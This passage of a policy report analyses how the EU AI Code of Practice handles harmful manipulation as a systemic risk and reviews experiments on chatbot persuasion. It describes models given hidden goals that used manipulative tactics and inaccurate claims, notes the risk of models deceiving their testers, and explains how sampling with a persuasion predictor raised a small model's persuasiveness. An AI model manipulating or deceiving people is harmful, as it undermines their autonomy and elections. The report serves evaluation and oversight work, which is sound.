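Supporters can cite Recital 110 of the Act, which names negative effects on democratic processes among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose models. The drafters cite this recital as a basis for the list. Manipulation of an election is also hard to remedy afterwards. Courts can annul a result over forged ballots, but it's much less clear what they should do when manipulated voters cast genuine ballots. A sceptic can answer that the recital gives many examples, including harmful bias, and that most of them are not on the list. So the harm to democracy explains why manipulation is serious, but not why covering it is mandatory when covering other serious risks is optional.

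The argument from fundamental rights has the same weakness. Manipulation interferes with people's freedom to form their own opinions, but discrimination is a more obvious violation of rights, and the chairs took it off the list. Treating the two differently makes sense only if manipulation depends more on frontier capabilities. That is plausible, because a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, or worse, but is unlikely to win over a well-informed official in a long conversation.

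The precautionary principle gives better support for listing manipulation. In the recitals of the European Commission's chapter, signatories recognise the principle's importance for risks where the scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". They also accept that identifying risks should take account of where adoption and research are heading. Both points apply to manipulation. Researchers can't yet say how much a persuasive model would change an election, and it would be unwise to wait for an election to find out.

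Precaution alone could justify listing almost any poorly understood risk. The Code limits this with a separate principle of proportionality, under which the depth of an assessment should match the risk. A developer with good evidence that its model adds little to the risk of manipulation can therefore assess it in less depth than biological weapons. The developer must still consider manipulation, and that requirement is a large part of what the entry achieves. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a supportive analysis, counts the requirement to consider specific types of risk as an advance on companies' existing practice.

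### The case against inclusion

Manipulation can decide an election through many small effects, even when there is no attack or accident that anyone could point to. Suppose ten million people vote and a campaign reaches half of them. If it makes one in a hundred of those people switch from one candidate to the other, 50,000 votes change sides and the gap between the candidates moves by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point, which is more than the winning margin in many elections.

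The objection is stronger as a point about measurement. A developer would struggle to detect a 1% effect before release, and opposing campaigns using the same model might cancel each other out, which pathogens don't do. A concrete scenario is also harder to write for slow persuasion than for an attack. The Signatory Taskforce, a Commission group for companies that have signed the Code, was still discussing how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

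Critics can also argue that there is nothing for a safeguard to block. Making a biological weapon requires particular technical steps that a model can refuse to help with. A propagandist mostly needs good writing and an understanding of the audience, as does anyone running a vaccination campaign, so a filter strict enough to stop the propaganda would also stop the campaign. OpenAI has used a related argument to justify handling persuasion through usage rules and monitoring.

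The chairs anticipated part of this in the second draft, where they accepted that developers might be able to assess some risks they could not reduce. They cut that passage from the third draft along with the other practical considerations, but the point still holds, because a regulator can use an honest assessment even if the developer has no way to reduce the risk.

Some safeguards don't depend on blocking a step. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes a survey of 76 experts, including specialists in democratic processes. Of 27 measures, the most widely supported were incident reporting and both independent audits and risk assessments before release, each with the agreement of more than 60% of the experts in all four risk areas. These are opinions about what would work, not measurements, but the experts thought the measures were useful against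 more than weapons. The European Partnership for Democracy suggests watermarks on AI-generated political content and limits on "hyper-personalisation" around elections. Watermarks would help more with fake videos than with text, which a campaign can rewrite.

Another difficulty is that people's political beliefs have many causes, including politicians' lies, partisan newspapers and voters' own grievances. If trust in elections falls after a new model is released, nobody can tell how much of the fall the model caused. This would be a serious problem for a law that made developers pay for the damage, but the Code only requires them to assess what their model adds. They face a similar task with cyber-attacks, because criminals have other tools too.

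The remaining argument is that Europe already has laws for this, namely the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's high-risk category for systems intended to influence votes. The chairs relied on this kind of reasoning when they shortened the list. But the European Partnership for Democracy points out that the high-risk category depends on what a system is intended for, which is hard to prove for a tool with many uses, and that it excludes campaign software whose output voters never see directly.

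Platform law mostly applies once content reaches a large platform, where researchers and journalists can often find it too. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and if the chatbot belongs to a small company, the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk don't apply to it. The developer of the underlying model can at least test how the model behaves in such conversations before people use it.

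## What must a signatory do to assess the risk?

The safety chapter has one procedure for assessing all systemic risks. The chapter's ten commitments don't mention manipulation. It appears only in Appendix 1, in the entry on harmful manipulation and the lists of risk sources. Each signatory therefore has to work out how to apply general instructions, such as estimating "the probability and severity of harm", to manipulation.

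Here, "must" refers to what a signatory has promised to do. The European Commission says in its Q&A on the Code that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act.

Signatories complete the full procedure before placing a model on the market, and again whenever they must update its Model Report. In between, they run lighter tests at points they choose, for instance after a certain amount of training or before more people get access. They can reuse earlier work that still applies to the model.

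### Scenarios

Measure 2.1 automatically includes manipulation as a specified risk, so signatories begin their work on it with Measure 2.2, which requires them to write scenarios of how the harm could come about. The scenarios need only be "appropriate" in number and level of detail.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter uses "appropriate" throughout, and its glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. According to the recitals, this will often require at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. But the signatory makes the first judgement about what is suitable.

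A useful manipulation scenario would specify who uses the model, whom they target, what the model adds and what harm follows. One scenario might involve a covert campaign aimed at two million voters, and another might involve slowly deceiving a central banker, which would need a different test. A signatory that wrote only about elections might measure mass persuasion well but not test how its model performs in a long conversation with an expert.

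Signatories have little to copy from when they assess this risk. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the Code. Its August 2025 version contains 17 example scenarios on cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and models that deceive their developers. One scenario mentions persuasion in passing, but none is about manipulating the public or a decision-maker.

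### Evidence from outside the model

Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather information that doesn't depend on any one model. The Code suggests methods such as literature reviews, analyses of competing models, incident databases and interviews with experts.

Several of these methods suit manipulation well. Research on political campaigns can indicate how long a change of opinion usually lasts. An analysis of competing models can show whether propagandists already have a free model that is just as persuasive. The Code also suggests interviewing and surveying lay people, including vulnerable groups, about how models affect them. Lay people may know a good deal about how a chatbot talked them into something, though they can say little about whether a model would help someone make nerve gas.

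Signatories decide how widely and deeply to search, but the effort must be appropriate to the risk. They must then use what they find when designing their tests.

### Tests of the model

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations in the modalities relevant to the risk. If one of the scenarios involves phone calls, a signatory should test the model's voice as well as its text. The tests must include some open-ended exploration, because a fixed set of questions can miss unexpected behaviour.

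Otherwise signatories have a wide choice. The tests can examine capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, so the Code doesn't explicitly require tests of both how persuasive a model can be and how often it manipulates people unprompted. The Code gives examples of methods but doesn't require any of them. They include question sets, red-teaming (adversarial testing), simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. A signatory could therefore assess manipulation without experimenting on people, if it could defend that choice as appropriate and state of the art.

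The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. This standard is demanding where research is mature, but elsewhere the forefront may be only a handful of experiments. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls cybersecurity testing "quite mature" but finds the evaluation of harmful manipulation to be in its early stages. Its examples include MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money, a very different task from manipulating an election. The study also finds that safety testing lacks common standards.

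The standard rises as research improves. A signatory that relied on a weak test because nothing better existed may have to update its Model Report once a much better test appears.

### How rigorous the tests must be

Appendix 3 sets standards for the tests in the full procedure. The tests need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and each is difficult to achieve when testing persuasion.

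Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test itself. Signatories can demonstrate it with large enough samples, for example, or by keeping the people who rate the outputs from knowing which model wrote them. Sample size is a serious obstacle when effects are small. Suppose a developer wants to detect a change of one percentage point in support for a candidate who starts near 50%. It compares people who have talked with the model to people who haven't, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of people in each group gives:

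n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

The developer would need nearly 80,000 participants. It would need fewer if it asked the same people before and after the conversation, or looked only for larger effects.

External validity means that a test result is a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. A participant paid to read a chatbot's arguments is in a different situation from a voter who can close the window, or who hears the other side's arguments an hour later. The Code lets signatories show external validity by, for example, documenting how the test differs from real conditions. This documentation makes the result easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the test more realistic.

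A test is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This is harder to achieve with human participants, because news since the first experiment may have changed their opinions. Signatories can demonstrate reproducibility through peer review or by giving the AI Office their data and methods securely, so they don't have to publish the test.

### Elicitation

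Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capabilities. A chatbot can be much better at manipulation than ordinary use suggests, because it may refuse to write propaganda, or write it badly without a good prompt. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in their scenarios.

If the scenario involves a state propaganda agency, the testers should use the methods such an agency would use. They might supply personal data about the targets, have the model write fifty versions of a message and pick the best, or train it further on successful propaganda. If the scenario involves a lone activist, the testers can do much less. A signatory that considers only amateurs will therefore also test its model less rigorously.

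The tests must also match how people are likely to use the model. If a company plans to put the model in a companion app that remembers months of conversation, a five-message test with a user the model has no memory of isn't enough.

Signatories must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. If the decision to release the model depends on safeguards, signatories must test whether those safeguards withstand determined attempts to get round them.

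### Who does the testing

Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, having designed a recognised evaluation, or three years' work in the field. The Code doesn't specify which fields are relevant to manipulation. Psychology and political science are obvious candidates, as is experience investigating influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to shift public opinion.

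The teams must have adequate staff, computing power and access, including, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time. The Code gives the example of at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is long enough for many automated tests, but a study of whether people still hold their new opinions a month later would take longer.

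Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. They are also exempt if they can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter more for manipulation than for cyber-attacks, because fewer people have tested models for manipulation.

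### Modelling and estimating the risk

Under Measure 3.3, signatories model the pathways by which a scenario could lead to harm, because a test score alone doesn't establish the risk. For the campaign against two million voters to cause harm, the organisers have to get the model to cooperate, reach their audience and change people's minds, and the change has to last until polling day.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on facts about the world outside the model. Suppose that 10% of the two million voters pay attention, that the model changes the vote of 3% of those, and that a third of the changes last:

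2,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.03 × ⅓ = 2,000 votes

If half the voters paid attention, the result would be 10,000 votes with the same model. Only the 3% comes from a persuasion test. The developer has to estimate the other figures from research on campaigns and from past influence operations.

Measure 3.4 then requires signatories to estimate how probable and severe the harm is. They can express the estimate as a number, a label such as "moderate", or a combination such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". When nobody knows how many voters would pay attention, a number often implies more precision than the evidence supports. But labels are harder to check, since two companies may label the same risk differently.

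### Monitoring after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor the model for as long as it is on the market to check whether the risk is still acceptable. The Code's examples include collecting user feedback, watching social media for patterns of use, and analysing records of conversations in ways that protect privacy. A signatory that runs its own chatbot must monitor the model there too.

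Monitoring is especially important for a risk that depends on real audiences, but it's difficult because different companies hold different parts of the evidence. The developer may see someone ask for 400 comments in the voices of different pensioners, while the social network sees only the comments. If another company built the product, the developer may see little of either. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office raised with signatories the question of how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests.

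Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, including its written reasoning where available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. An academic who found that a chatbot was manipulating its users could therefore publish over the company's objections. But the company only has to give access to an "adequate number" of evaluators, and it sets the criteria for choosing them.

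### Why manipulation needs a capability tier

Measure 4.1 is probably the hardest part of the procedure to apply to manipulation. In its Framework, each signatory has to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks it must do this with systemic risk tiers, which have to meet three conditions:

- The signatory defines them in terms of what the model can do. It may add propensities, estimates of risk or other suitable metrics.
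- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

Point (1)(b) lets a signatory use acceptance criteria other than tiers if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not a specified one. For example, a company that identifies damage to public mental health as a systemic risk could argue that tiers don't fit and set a limit on the rate of harmful conversations instead. It can't do this for manipulation, which is a specified risk. Nor can it replace the tier with a usage policy and a team that looks for influence operations, though it may need both as safeguards.

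The rule arguably fits manipulation badly, because the harm depends so heavily on a model's reach. The Code partly allows for this by letting a signatory add the number of users to a tier as another metric, but a tier can't consist of user numbers alone.

The case for the rule is that developers can test a capability before release, when they can still reconsider releasing the model. Without the rule, a signatory could also declare manipulation too complicated to measure and set a vague criterion that every model would pass.

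A tier is "measurable" only if someone can find out whether a model has reached it. A tier defined as "able to undermine democracy" would fail that test, but "changes more minds than a professional campaigner in a controlled experiment" could pass if the signatory specified the experiment. The Code doesn't explicitly demand a number, so a structured rating by experts might qualify if different experts reached similar verdicts. The tier must still meet a stricter standard than the estimate under Measure 3.4, which can be a single word.

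The requirement to define an unreached tier makes signatories plan ahead. The Framework must outline the safeguards that each tier would require. It must also estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, though a range of dates is enough. A tier that no conceivable model could reach would also satisfy the third condition, but signatories must justify their tiers and show how using them keeps the risk acceptable. The AI Office can dispute that justification.

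METR's template shows how much harder it is to define a measurable risk tier for manipulation than for cyber-attacks. Its lowest cyber tier applies when a model solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For biological weapons, it uses the scores of models whose developers had already taken special precautions. For manipulation, METR quotes the Code's definition, says that developers should define a measurable tier, and leaves the space after "Risk tier:" blank, even in the November 2025 version. This suggests that there was no obvious candidate, though it doesn't prove that a good tier is impossible, since METR presents the document as an example with gaps for developers to fill.

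The AI Office has sought help with the same problem. In a tender notice, the European Commission asked for contractors to run workshops on each of the specified risks and produce scenarios and "corresponding thresholds". It also wanted new evaluation tools that would be private to the Commission. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the tender was worth €9.08 million, and one of its six lots was for harmful manipulation. The notice describes the thresholds as a basis for further work on evaluations, so signatories would still have to write their own tiers.

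Signatories must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model has reached a risk tier. The margin should allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that people bypass, and improvements to the model after the test. Suppose a tier begins where a model changes the minds of 10% of participants, and the test result is 8%, with a plausible range from 5% to 11%. A careful signatory would treat the tier as reached because the range extends above 10%.

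### The decision to release and the safeguards

A signatory may still release a model that has reached a tier, but under Measure 4.2 it may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, individually and overall. Safeguards can make them acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, the signatory must act before it proceeds. It can withhold the model, restrict access or withdraw a version already on the market. It must also add safeguards as necessary and assess the risks again.

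Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be appropriate and robust enough to withstand people who try to break them. The Code's examples, none of which is specific to manipulation, include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages.

METR is more concrete here than on tiers. It suggests that developers avoid training or prompting a model to secretly influence users' opinions, publish the instructions they give it, and monitor for large-scale political propaganda. They could also coordinate with companies whose products reach large populations or powerful people. METR's measures for biological weapons are stricter: filters should "robustly prevent" harmful outputs, and thousands of hours of attempts should fail to find a general way around them. For manipulation, filters and monitoring are only meant to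 "limit" misuse. That seems realistic, because a propagandist's requests can closely resemble a health campaigner's.

### The Model Report

Commitment 7 brings the results together in the Model Report. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 list what it has to contain, and these items matter most for manipulation:

- how the signatory intends the model to behave, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before a conversation) and the topics on which it should refuse
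- why the risk is acceptable, with the safety margin, and what would make that conclusion fail
- the scenarios' results, the risk estimates, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards and with the model fully elicited
- all relevant test results, how the testers obtained them, and how the model compares with humans where that applies
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
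- any available reports from external evaluators, or the reasons why there were none

The samples may be more revealing than the scores. A score can show that a model changed many people's minds, but not whether it used good evidence or invented statistics. AI Office staff can tell the difference by reading the conversations, and can request more of them. The system prompt is also useful because it would show any instruction to favour one party.

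Measure 7.7 lets a signatory deliver the report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. In that case, the signatory must send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape. So for up to three weeks after release, the AI Office could have a company's argument that the manipulation risk is acceptable but not the full test results behind it.

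Signatories must update the report if they have reason to think their justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has new tools or people have started using it differently. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

### Serious incidents

Signatories also promise to report serious incidents in which their model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the initial report depends on the kind of harm and is counted from the day the signatory learns of the model's involvement. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

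| Harm | Deadline | How manipulation might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | A model deceives the operator of a power grid |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | A model tricks an employee into revealing a password |
| Death | 10 days | A chatbot talks a user into suicide |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | A campaign illegally exploits voters' personal data |

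Election interference isn't on the list. The closest category is an infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which has a 15-day reporting deadline. It applies only if a legal obligation is breached, such as the data protection rules or the ban on manipulative AI in Article 5. Even if a large campaign of misleading but lawful messages changed an election result, it might breach neither, and the signatory would then have no clear duty to report it as a serious incident.

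If such a campaign undermined the signatory's reasons for calling the risk acceptable, the signatory would still have to update the Model Report. A campaign that the company stopped in time might be a "near miss", the Code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Signatories must take near misses into account when they look for risks.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

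Appendix 2 exempts signatories from some duties when a new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has completed the full procedure, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The signatory must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a new model can qualify for manipulation but not for cyber-attacks. A model qualifies only if the signatory foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk.

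If a model qualifies, the signatory doesn't need external evaluators for that risk before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory also doesn't have to send updates every six months. The signatory must still identify the risk, write scenarios, run tests and submit a Model Report.

The exemption has a weakness when applied to manipulation. A model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody tested how persuasive it was, provided that nothing else suggests an unacceptable risk. The official text also doesn't specify what a "relevant" benchmark measures. An unofficial online copy by one of the vice-chairs, Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), has stricter wording, calling for benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, but only the official version counts. Still, a comparison of manipulation risk based only on mathematics and coding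 scores would be hard to defend.

Benchmarks also don't measure changes in audience. If a company takes a model that only programmers used and puts a version with identical scores into a messaging app with 300 million users, the model can shift public opinion much more than before. The signatory should catch this when it compares scenarios, since the new audience makes new scenarios possible.

### What the public can see

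Where Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries, they can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

The published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. A company could arguably meet that requirement by stating that it tested its model for harmful manipulation, found a moderate risk and trained the model to refuse certain requests. Readers wouldn't learn what the test was or how close the model came to the next risk tier. Signatories must keep a detailed description of the evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, and the AI Office can ask for it.

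## What can current tests of AI manipulation show?

Researchers test AI manipulation in experiments with people, in conversations between AI models, and in simulated societies of AI agents. The experiments with people provide strong evidence that a chatbot can change opinions in a single conversation. They are weaker evidence about harmful manipulation, the risk in the Code, because most of them count every change of mind, whether the model used good arguments or tricks.

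### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Google DeepMind has run some of the few experiments specifically on manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

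Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance on whether the police should use live facial recognition. The researchers then randomly put them into three groups:

- One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and orders to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Another talked with a model that had a hidden goal but no such orders. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
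- The rest had no AI and turned over cards with arguments for one side.

Afterwards, all participants gave their opinion again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign group. The campaign groups, investment funds and food supplements in the studies were fictitious.

The researchers separately measured whether a model succeeds in changing people's beliefs or behaviour (efficacy) and how often it uses manipulative tactics (propensity).

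The odds ratios for efficacy compare each AI group with the people who read cards. A ratio of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards. In finance, among participants who were undecided or already leaned towards the fund the model promoted, 49% became much more convinced after talking with a model instructed to manipulate, compared with 17% after reading the cards. The odds of becoming much more convinced were 316 to 328 in the AI group and 99 to 489 in the card group, giving an odds ratio of 4.76.

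| Outcome | Model's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view strengthened | Manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04† |
| Existing view strengthened | Goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| View reversed | Manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| View reversed | Goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79† |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Manipulate | 1.34 | 1.20† | 1.07† |
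| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.16† | 1.05† |
| Committed money | Manipulate | 1.25† | 1.52 | 1.16† |
| Committed money | Goal only | 1.25† | 1.38 | 1.02† |

† The 95% confidence interval includes 1, so the difference from the cards could be chance.

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, so its success on one subject was a poor guide to its success on another. The cards partly explain the difference. Among people who already leaned the model's way or were undecided, the model with orders to manipulate strengthened the views of a fairly similar share in each subject (56% in public policy, 49% in finance and 59% in health). But the cards strengthened the views of 58% in health and only 17% in finance, so the very high ratio in finance owes as much to weak cards as to a persuasive model. The model's lead in finance is more convincing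 for reversed views, since 65% of the people who had leaned the other way changed sides, compared with 55% in health.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest the health cards worked well because they looked like reviews from focus groups. They also suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made its conversation duller, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on those topics. Whatever the cause, a developer can't test a model on investments and assume the result holds for elections.

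Results also varied by country, with India differing from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pooled the experimental groups, so they show that people in India responded differently to the tasks, but not that the AI had a larger or smaller effect there.

To measure propensity, the researchers used an AI judge to look for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a goal. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about public policy almost equally often, and the small differences between them could be due to chance.

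This comparison is the most relevant to the Code. Both versions argued for one side, but only one was instructed to manipulate, so the difference between them roughly measures what manipulation adds to one-sided advocacy. There was no detectable difference in public policy, but the version instructed to manipulate strengthened more people's views in finance and health and reversed more people's views in health.

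Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when the model maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But these are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. A model might also appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

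The studies have good internal validity by the Code's standards because they had large samples and assigned people at random. The main weakness is that the AI groups had a conversation while the other groups read cards, so the difference in format may explain part of the effect. The researchers also checked the AI judge against human ratings only for public policy, so they have no human-rated propensity results for finance or health.

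It is harder to establish whether the results apply outside the studies. King (2026) warns in Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The studies also covered only text conversations in which the model itself tried to influence the person it was talking to. They therefore don't show how useful Gemini would be to a propagandist who wants to generate 500 fake comments.

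Google DeepMind has published the materials needed to repeat the studies. It has corrected the correlations it reported between tactics and outcomes, after finding an error in how it had filtered the data.

### Experiments on political persuasion

Researchers have tested political persuasion on many more people, though usually without separating manipulation from honest argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 models, which argued for one side of one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

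In the last of the three experiments, the four commercial models moved opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in Nature, describes a study by Lin and colleagues in the same issue. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. The study included similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions about the subject.

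Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But these results are measured in points on a scale of support, and someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 will almost certainly still vote for the opponent.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared models with advertising more directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, four models argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that US states charge their own residents. Talking with a model raised the share of people who agreed by 20.3 percentage points, and a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models raised agreement by 13.6 points, compared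 with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault showed people a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers adapted a figure from an earlier study. The chatbot also had more time to persuade people, since it typically wrote about 600 words.

A comparison with human persuaders is fairer, because people can hold conversations too. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited four kinds of human persuaders: ordinary people, winners of a three-week persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The four highest-ranked persuaders in a group could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far the human persuaders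 moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

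The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and reply length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The lead might therefore be much smaller in a phone call, where the AI can't deliver 300 words at once.

People in opinion surveys may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. Hackenburg and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a final experiment on donations to Save the Children, in which the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money.

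### Do more capable models persuade better?

The Code covers only risks specific to the most capable models, so it matters whether persuasiveness grows with general capability. The evidence suggests it does, but less than one might expect.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model trained with ten times as much computing power shifted people's views by about 1.6 points more. This trend was clearest among open models that the researchers had given identical further training. They found no reliable trend among commercial models, which each company trains further in its own way.

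Post-training, the further training after a model's main training, mattered more. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. That difference is bigger than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Training them on 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect. It worked better to train another model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, have the chatbot draft at least 12 replies each time, and send the one rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 to 9 points, similar to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small group of propagandists could do something similar, though they would need a model that predicts persuasiveness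 well. The one in the experiment was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations.

Other studies differ on whether more capable models are more persuasive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI on nine controversial topics, which found a strong correlation between general capability and success at persuading people. But Chen and colleagues found Grok 4 the least persuasive of their first four models, although xAI had reported a very high score for it on a test of expert knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive. All four were still more persuasive than the advertisements, which an older Claude model had only matched in an earlier study.

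Frontier models are more persuasive in short text conversations, but suitable training can make a much weaker model nearly as persuasive. That counts against treating this kind of persuasion as specific to frontier models. The experiments didn't test whether the same is true of campaigns that last for weeks.

### Personalisation, accuracy and lasting effects

Personalised targeting is one of the three means of manipulation in the Code, but experimental results differ on how much it increases persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information such as participants' age, party, initial opinions and reasons for holding them. On average, this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

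Other researchers have found much larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. Both the persuader and the information differed, so the result can't be attributed to personalisation alone. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which messages that fitted people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. They think that different definitions of personalisation may explain some of the disagreement. A chatbot could also learn much more about someone from months of private conversation than a few facts about their age and politics.

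Facts were more persuasive than personal details. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, and the best one, instructing the model to provide facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Two methods that human campaigners use, appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing" (long, personal conversations with voters), did worse than the simple instruction.

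An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive feature they had studied would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

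The falsehoods don't seem to make the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the Science and Nature studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies were no more compelling than the truth. This may not help the developer much under the Code, since unintended falsehoods can still count as deception.

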